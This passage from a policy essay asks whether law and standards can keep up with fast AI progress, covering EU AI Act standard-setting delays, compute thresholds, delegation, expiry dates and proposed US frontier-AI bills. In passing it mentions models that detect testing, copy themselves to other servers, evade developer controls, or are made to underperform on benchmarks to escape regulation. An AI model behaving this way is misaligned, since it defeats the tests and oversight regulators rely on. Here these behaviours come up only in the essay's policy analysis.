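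Small changes in d make a large difference, though. Suppose the acceleration at Anthropic spread to the whole field and shortened the four-month doubling time by a factor of 1.9. Then d would be about 2.1 months, and 39 months would bring 380,000-fold growth. With the factor of 1.4 for all developers, growth would be about 13,000-fold. Both calculations assume that the time horizon rises in step with the capabilities index. Naam describes a rule of thumb along these lines, but nobody knows whether it will hold. If a model starts with a one-hour horizon, the 3.5 million-fold growth in the table would take it to tasks that need about 1,800 years of full-time human work. It isn't clear that such tasks exist, at least as single tasks one could give a model.

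Even the modest figures are easy to misread. If a model starts with a horizon of one minute, 860-fold growth takes it to a little over 14 hours. The model goes from almost certain failure to slightly better than even odds on a ten-hour task, but changes very little on a ten-second task, which it could usually do already. This doesn't make it 860 times as intelligent, useful or dangerous. Nor does it make the law 860 times as outdated, since some rules, such as a ban on selling people's medical records, are as good after ten doublings as they were before.

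Critics also doubt that the horizon measures real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks can be scored automatically, seldom penalize mistakes and involve no other agents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. METR accepts part of this criticism, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and its human times as closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

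This criticism casts more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the growth rate. If METR overstated every horizon by a factor of ten, the doubling time would be the same. It would change only if the overstatement grew over time, and Naam argues that this is happening. Naam calculates that agents inside AI companies reach 80% success only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than such extrapolations predicted.

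At lower success rates, however, OpenAI's figures show fast growth on real work too. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Unless researchers started handing over easier work, the length of task at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. A doubling time of just under seven months would still mean roughly 47-fold growth over 39 months.

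The success rate that matters depends on the law's purpose. A hospital can't use a system that gets every fifth dose wrong, so it may have to wait while reliability slowly improves, which would give lawmakers longer to prepare. But a criminal who can try a cyberattack a hundred times needs only one success, so rules against misuse have to keep up with the faster trend.

### Is the pacing problem real?

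Many experts think the gap in speed between AI and the law is serious. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI development outpaces governance cycles. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, which is close to the Collingridge dilemma. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, who has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, considers the mismatch in speed the greatest challenge.

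A legislator who relied on the February 2026 report to decide what AI agents can do would have been badly out of date by the summer. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and Naam puts the length of task that model can complete with 80% success at four hours.

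But it's doubtful that law must always fall behind technology, as the pacing problem is often taken to mean. One reason is that broad duties still apply when a company releases a new model. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, names no model or technique, so its wording suits a hiring program built with 2027 methods as well as one built with 2021 methods.

Much existing law already covers AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which is much older than chatbots. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption"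 to the laws on the books.

This is a good reply for many everyday harms, but less so for the most advanced systems. Somebody still has to decide what a broad duty requires of a model that came out last month, so some of the delay moves from the legislature to courts, agencies and standards committees. Liability law also works mostly after the harm has happened. Moffatt could go to a tribunal and get the money back, but there might be no comparable remedy if people lost control of a powerful AI system.

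Another objection is that legislatures can act quickly when they want to. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but only about eight months to amend it. Much of the remaining delay is deliberate. About four of the seven years between the AI Act's proposal and its full effect come after its publication, because lawmakers gave companies, authorities and standards bodies time to prepare and later extended that time. There may have been good reasons for this delay, but it doesn't show that parliaments can't act faster.

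But emergency laws are a mixed precedent. Legislators passed the Coronavirus Act when people were already dying and most of them agreed they had to act. AI rules are meant to come before a disaster, when there is less agreement and more time for lobbying. Speed also doesn't guarantee good rules. The EU used its fast amendment largely to postpone duties.

Finally, the claim that the law cannot keep up with AI is convenient for anyone who wants no law. A company can argue this year that it's too early to regulate because nobody understands the risks, and next year that any rule would be obsolete on arrival. If legislators accept these arguments, they won't try to regulate, and the law will fall behind. That is reason to be suspicious of the claim, especially when the speaker would have to pay for compliance, but it doesn't make the claim false. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report,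 has spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI and has no obvious interest in leaving it unregulated. Some proposals to slow AI development are also based on the premise that AI changes faster than the law.

The critics seem right that the gap is partly a political choice and that it varies a lot between kinds of rule. A duty to keep a system under human oversight can last for decades, but a list of required safety tests may not last as long because it depends on what models can do. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to solved in eight months, while California's law, which was quick by most standards, took twelve months to come into force.

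## Can standards bodies work faster than legislatures?

Legislators often leave the details of safety tests to standards bodies, because a list of tests written into a statute may be obsolete within a year. Standards bodies have engineers and can revise a document without a parliamentary majority. But the first European AI standard took almost 41 months to gain legal effect after the European Commission requested it, slightly longer than the 39 months the AI Act took from proposal to publication.

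### How standards bodies make a standard

The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. All four are made up of national organisations, such as Germany's DIN, which nominate experts and vote. Standards go through much the same stages in the international and European systems.

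| Stage | ISO/IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Member countries vote on whether to start, and several must promise to supply experts | The bodies adopt a work item, sometimes because the European Commission has requested it |
| Drafting | A working group writes drafts, and the committee comments until it reaches consensus | A working group of experts from the national bodies does the same |
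| Enquiry | Countries comment and vote, normally for 12 weeks | National bodies collect comments from the public and vote, normally for 12 weeks |
| Final vote | Countries vote yes or no for 8 weeks, unless the enquiry went well enough to skip this | National bodies hold a weighted vote for 8 weeks, with a similar exception |
| Publication | Countries may adopt the standard or ignore it | National bodies must adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it |

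The two votes alone take about 20 weeks, however quickly the draft is written. In practice, ISO projects usually take 18 to 36 months. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years. The Forum publishes its own guidance more quickly, so Meserole has some stake in the comparison.

If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, it grows 23-fold in 18 months and 512-fold in 36. This growth matters a lot for a standard on testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, but much less for one on keeping records.

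Drafting has no natural end because committees work by consensus. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important issues from any important group involved. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but the committee has to try to reconcile people who disagree before it outvotes them.

### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final text.

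The first request set a deadline of the end of April 2025 for the standards, which was later extended to August 2025. In April 2025 the standards bodies told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Slides in a working paper of the Council of the European Union then listed the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so companies would have received the standards around the time they had to comply, or later.

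The European Commission had already ruled out one shortcut, reusing an existing international standard for the AI Act's duty on quality management. ISO and IEC had published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, in 2023. The Commission found it unsuitable partly because ISO's management standards deal mainly with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act deals with harm to people. A hiring program that quietly rejects older applicants, for example, may do them serious harm while posing little risk to its maker.

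The Commission also had about a dozen officials review every draft in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. These are fairly basic problems for drafts due within months.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. If a draft did well at the enquiry stage, the bodies would skip the final vote and deal with any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

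Skipping the vote saves about two months, which isn't much for a project that is more than a year late. The small drafting group could save more time, but it was more controversial. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences, and that critics thought the measures weakened the principle of consensus.

The EU then changed the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for systems such as hiring tools by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the legislators blame the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, as well as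 member states' delays in setting up national authorities.

The AI Act did not make the high-risk duties conditional on finished standards. The EU could have let the duties start on time and left companies to prove compliance in their own way, although this would have been expensive and the results would probably have varied between countries. Many companies also had other reasons for wanting a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause and complained about unclear and overlapping rules in general. The late standards were a real problem, but they also gave people who already disliked the duties a convenient argument for delay.

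Late standards can delay a law that relies on them. This gives companies an incentive to argue at length over a standard, since doing so may postpone a duty they dislike. There's no good evidence that anyone in JTC 21 did this deliberately. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have strengthened the incentive by tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start.

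Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500 sensibly advises companies not to plan on another extension, but the August 2026 deadline was also fixed, and it was extended. The Omnibus also adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and other product laws. These should build on AI Act standards, most of which are still unfinished.

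### What the first harmonised standard covers

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2026) shows that the draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, when the bodies planned to publish it in January 2027. They beat that plan by about six months. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

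The draft took about 29 of the 41 months to reach the enquiry. The later stages, including the Commission's review, took less than a year. Part of the early delay was unavoidable because the committee couldn't know the Act's final wording until 2024. Measured from the Act's publication in July 2024, the standard took 27 months, which is ordinary by ISO's measure but slow compared with the pace of new model releases.

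A quality management system is a company's written set of procedures for making a product properly. BSI, the British standards body, lists the areas the Act requires this system to cover, including design, data management, testing, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. A company that sells hiring software, for example, would have to write down who checks the training data, how it tests a new version, and what it does when a supermarket reports that the program ranks older applicants last.

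Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement EN 18286 get a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 14, on human oversight. A company could follow the standard and still sell a program with a stop button that takes ten minutes to work, although its own testing should catch this.

Human oversight belongs to a separate draft on trustworthiness, one of the subjects on which CMS says consensus was proving especially difficult. The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards may make this draft harder to write. They ask for reproducible tests, and for requirements on the product's design and properties instead of on a company's competence or resources. A stop button can meet both criteria. A recruiter's alertness is harder to fit in, because it depends partly on the training and workload that the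 employer provides. (The Commission evidently allows some flexibility, since EN 18286 is mostly about how a company organises itself.)

### Why the work takes so long

The slides in the Council paper give some ordinary reasons for the delay: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. This inexperience is partly a side effect of openness. A committee that admits more people gets more points of view, but it also has to teach more of them how to write a testable requirement.

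A less ordinary reason for delay is that AI standards affect fundamental rights. When the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the standards in 2025, her office said that the standards bodies would have to make discretionary choices about protecting rights as well as technical ones, according to a statement republished in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants under 50 and 13% of those over 50. Engineers can measure the gap, but they aren't trained to judge whether three percentage points is acceptable. A parliament could settle this with a vote, while a standards committee has to keep discussing it and has less authority to decide.

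Defenders of consensus-based standard setting say that consensus can't be forced to meet a deadline, which seems right. If a committee has to finish by June, members who like the current draft can refuse to compromise and wait. The result may still be called consensus, but it will mostly reflect the views of whoever controlled the draft just before the deadline. Lawmakers can still set a deadline for the committee's exclusive right to do the work, and give the work to someone else if the committee misses it.

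### Would faster standards favour large companies?

Critics of the fast track also worry about who gets to write the standards. Large companies can pay people to sit on committees for years, so a small group of "already active" experts may include many of these company-funded members. A trade union with one AI expert will find it harder to respond if the committee circulates six drafts at once and allows a few weeks for comment.

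The group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer, and its code of conduct restricts members from revealing each other's affiliations. The Commission holds no official statistics on the question.

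Some details in the Commission's reply count against the complaint. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But these organisations don't have much money. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in every field, including AI, which might pay for a handful of specialists.

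A slow process also favours large companies, however. The Commission says that long procedures and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for consumer groups, unions and similar organisations. A company can fund an expert for five years more easily than a charity can. So speeding up doesn't obviously shift power towards industry overall. The effect probably depends on which part gets faster. A small organisation could benefit from a year less of meetings, but not from having its comments ignored until the next edition.

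The Commission defended the process by pointing out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The fast track introduced in October 2025 weakens that defence, because it lets the committee publish the standard first and answer those comments later. The standard could then provide a presumption of conformity for years despite problems that commenters had already pointed out.

The Ombudswoman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman,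 2026). The inquiry took 14 months and ended six weeks after the first standard took legal effect.

This is also hard to fix for a legal reason. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after it has published a standard's reference. Before then, it treats drafts and minutes as the standards bodies' commercial material. People can therefore read a standard once it applies to them but may never learn who argued for its wording.

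### Quicker routes

If drafting takes most of the time, it makes sense to start with a better draft. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot of this approach, called "zero drafts". NIST collects suggestions from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text, and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. It began with subjects such as documenting datasets and models, and testing AI systems. People who can't afford to join a committee can influence the text early, when it's easiest to change.

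A zero draft doesn't remove the votes, and the committee is free to reopen every question that NIST thought it had answered. It probably helps most with definitions and methods, where people mainly lack a decent text. It would help less with the acceptable error rate for a hiring program, where they disagree about the answer. (Some bills in the US Congress would go further and set deadlines for standards.)

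The European Commission's fallback is to write common specifications itself, which requires no consensus among industry experts. But in its early 2026 reply to the Ombudswoman, it said it had no plans to write any for the AI Act. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. That was a reasonable way to support JTC 21, but it also meant the committee faced no real threat of the Commission taking over its work.

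Common specifications aren't always quick either. The EU's medical device law required the Commission to write them for products such as cosmetic contact lenses and liposuction equipment. Legislators moved the deadline from May 2020 to May 2021, and the Commission adopted the specifications in December 2022. Officials also need technical experts, often the same ones standards bodies use. The best argument for common specifications may be accountability, since the European Parliament can question the Commission in public about a bad one.

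Industry bodies can be much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it has published technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. It doesn't have to hold 20 weeks of national votes, and its members know more about these models than almost anyone. But they are describing how to judge their own products. The reports have no legal force, which limits both their usefulness and the damage they can do if they are too lenient. They seem most valuable as a starting point for a standard, provided people outside the industry can change them.

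Standards bodies could also work on two tracks. ISO already publishes "technical specifications" and "publicly available specifications", which need less agreement than a full standard and let a committee release something while the subject is still developing. A committee could put the tests that change with each generation of models into documents like these, and keep the slow process for durable requirements and for choices about rights. But only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a company that followed the quick document would get no presumption of conformity. If the EU changed that, companies and critics would fight over the quick documents as hard as they fight over the slow ones, which might slow down the quick process too.

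### Does any standard cover the control of frontier models?

Some standards address control in general. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers matters such as whether an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes between the system and a person. This is useful for a warehouse robot or a driving system, where the main problem is handing over control cleanly.

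No standard from ISO/IEC or from CEN and CENELEC appears to set specific requirements for keeping frontier models under control. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems such as the hiring program. Frontier models raise other questions, such as how to test a model that can tell when someone is testing it, or what would show that it can't copy itself to another server. Standards normally record what competent engineers already agree on. There isn't much agreement on these questions yet, so speeding up the committees wouldn't be enough to produce a standard.

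Europe's closest thing to a standard on loss of control is its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from hundreds of participants, and finished in July 2025 after about ten months. They missed their legal deadline by two months but were still far quicker than JTC 21, largely because the chairs could decide after hearing objections. However, the code leaves the risk tiers and many of the tests to each developer, and a standard would have to replace these with a test that gives comparable results for every developer's models.

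## Can a law be written so that it keeps up?

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice applies only to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but these thresholds go out of date faster than almost anything else in a statute.

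### How a compute threshold ages

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOPs used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is capable enough to warrant the extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total:

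C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters, so N = 10^11. With 13 trillion tokens of data, C is 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13, or 7.8 × 10^24, just below the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens, C is 1.2 × 10^25, just above it. To reach California's line, the company would need about 167 trillion tokens. The 13-trillion-token and 20-trillion-token versions would probably behave much alike, but only the second triggers the EU's duties. This isn't a big objection, because every threshold has borderline cases.

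A more serious problem is that the threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get more from the same training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One of these lets the model use more compute to write out intermediate steps when it answers a question. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so if the model in the example writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses 10^16 FLOP. A billion such answers would use 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold, but none of it would count because it isn't training compute. A model below the threshold could therefore do better than one above it by working longer on each question.

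The EU anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting in 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass.

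Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would instead define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody knows a model's scores until the developer has trained it, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could make its model do badly on purpose. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its AI business brings in over $500 million a year or it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, even if one found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

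### Outcomes, delegation, expiry dates and defaults

A legislator can also leave out the number and state the result companies must achieve. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament chose those words before offices had personal computers, and they apply just as well to a warehouse full of robots. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators debating a similar approach to AI in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are meeting a "duty of care", which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

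Someone still has to decide what is reasonable. Inspectors and courts can learn from decades of warehouse injuries, but there's no such record for loss of control over AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would depend on such a judgment. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh this risk.

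Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 50, the expected cost is $20 billion and the model fails. Nobody has a good way to tell these two probabilities apart, so the wording could last for decades but do little to settle which models pass. The bill does at least give that judgement to a licensed outside body instead of the developer.

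Legislators can also delegate the details. Illegal drug makers used to evade bans by changing a molecule slightly so that it was no longer on the list of banned substances. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily. Today such a ban can start 30 days after notice, last two years, and be extended for a third. Drug makers can change the molecule again, but officials can respond in weeks without asking Congress.

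Delegation works only if officials use the power, and they can use it to loosen a rule as well as to tighten it. Delegated power has also become less secure in the United States. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) points out that after recent Supreme Court decisions, presidents can dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies without giving a reason, and judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Companies therefore have a better chance of defeating a rule in court, and a president who dislikes a rule can replace the official who made it.

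Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a law. A House draft from June 2026 would end the powers of the federal AI testing centre three years after enactment, according to ArcaMax. The best-known American precedent is probably the part of the Patriot Act that let investigators collect business records. Congress had to keep renewing that power, and in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, it used a renewal to end the bulk collection of phone records. In 2020 Congress failed to agree on another renewal and the power lapsed.

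People who worry about surveillance may welcome that outcome, but if a safety rule lapsed the same way, companies would be free of it because Congress was deadlocked. An expiry date favours whoever prefers no law, and for AI safety rules that will often be the companies that have to follow them. Legislators could avoid this by making the duties permanent and putting the expiry date on exemptions, so that a deadlock would make the law stricter.

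Default rules use the same idea. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide how companies must treat hazardous waste before they bury it. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, burying any of the remaining listed wastes would become illegal. This gave waste companies a reason to want the rules on time, and the agency met the deadline. Kornbluh wants Congress to use such defaults for AI. This would reverse the incentive in Europe, where late standards helped companies get their duties postponed. A law could, for example, set a date by which the responsible agency must publish tests for loss of control, and if the agency misses it, ban the release of models above a certain capability until the tests are published.

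But the agency already had some idea how to treat the waste. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one federal plan for AI because its most important requirements need methods that don't exist yet, including metrics for loss of control. Setting a deadline doesn't guarantee that researchers will find them. An agency under pressure might publish a poor test to stop the default from taking effect, and companies that passed it would look safer than they were. Even for hazardous waste, a court struck down part of the 1990 rules two years later. A legislature can also postpone the deadline as it approaches, as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

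### Private regulators under public supervision

All of these designs still need someone who can write and run good tests, and governments find it hard to hire such people. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments let private companies do this part. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was also affiliated with OpenAI at the time.)

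In a market for regulating self-driving cars, for example, the government would set a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods can keep accidents below that rate. One might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect dangerous driving, while another might rely on written rules and inspections. Every car company would have to buy a licensed regulator's services, but could choose which one and switch later. The government would keep measuring accidents, and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers' cars exceeded the maximum rate.

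The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but they aren't supposed to compete on how safe the cars are, because the licence sets that. Hadfield and Clark think the competition would attract money and engineers into inventing new ways to regulate, much as competition does for AI itself. When the technology changed, the legislature wouldn't have to act unless people wanted a different accident rate.

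California is about to try something like this. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that creates a state register of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In November 2026 a group of experts including Hadfield recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

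In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a single standards body with no competitors, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Industry would pay for most of the new body, and independent experts would sit on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market.

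The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop any that had become too easy. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If these updates happened on time, they would be far faster than any legislature or standards committee has managed. FINRA itself isn't always that fast, because the SEC has to approve many of its rule changes and can take up to 240 days over a difficult one.

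In July 2026 Hassabis hoped to have the new body running within months, ideally by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In early December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed the body among ideas that people had floated. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

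### Would the companies control their own regulator?

Under both proposals, companies would pay the people who judge them, and a regulator that depends on its customers may end up serving their interests, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that turned out to be nearly worthless. Hadfield and Clark cite this case themselves, along with the Boeing 737 MAX, where underfunded federal oversight of the aircraft failed to prevent two crashes.

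FINRA's record is also disputed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately (quoted in Ramzanali and Lenhart). Even if that's too harsh, FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC can overrule it. An AI body without such laws behind it would probably be weaker. In a coalition letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits.

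Hadfield and Clark reply that public regulators get captured too, through lobbying, campaign money and their dependence on industry for information. They argue that private regulators could make the government's work easier, because officials would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The regulators would also have a reason to report rivals who cheat. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. A single multi-year agreement would cover both funding and access to models, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either.

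This reply is fairly convincing for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent enough that the government would soon notice if one regulator's customers had too many. But for loss of control of a frontier model, a lenient regulator and a strict one would both have a clean record until the first disaster. Similarly, the rating agencies' generous ratings looked fine for as long as house prices rose.

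A competitive market for private regulators is also poorly suited to frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. There are somewhat more frontier developers than that, but few enough that a private regulator could lose a large part of its income if one left. A single regulator modeled on FINRA would avoid this problem because developers couldn't switch to a more lenient rival, but it would also remove the competition to invent better tests, which was the reason for having a market.

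### How would the American bills be updated?

Congress had passed no federal law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but its members had several plans for one, which would adapt to changes in the technology in different ways.

| Plan | Who would set or apply the detailed rules | How the rules could change |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | The standards agency NIST, national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies | Agencies publish hazard levels within six months, with no schedule for later revisions |
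| Beyer-Jacobs bill (SAFE AI Act) | Testers assigned by the government | Sponsors promise that it will adapt, and states may add stricter rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers write safety plans, which registered evaluators review | Evaluators could improve their methods, but the bill lists the dangers that justify blocking a model |
| FRONTIER Act | An official in the Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | The official makes new rules within narrow limits |

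*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (Kelly, 2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, modeled on those the US government uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while models are being built. Six months is very fast for a government standard, but AI will keep changing after that. The examiners would probably be the first to notice that a hazard level was out of date, so it would make sense to give them a formal way to reopen it.

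Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the sponsors were still collecting advice on the text. Kornbluh says government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. States offer one clear route for updates, since the bill would leave them free to pass stricter laws and California spent only a year on SB 53.

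Anthropic's draft would close much of that route by overriding some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report citing Politico, describes the draft's test for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. If a fourth kind of danger appeared, Congress would presumably have to amend the law before the department could seek to block a model over it.

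A precise list protects companies from arbitrary orders. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. On 30 November, Amodei outlined stricter ideas, including risk assessments before developers train advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

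It matters a lot how easily a law can be updated in the United States because passing a new one is so hard. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats in November. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects to be pretty hard. An amendment would face the same obstacles as the original law, so Congress may get only one good opportunity in several years. The first bill should therefore include any power to update the rules.

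### Does enforcement matter more than wording?

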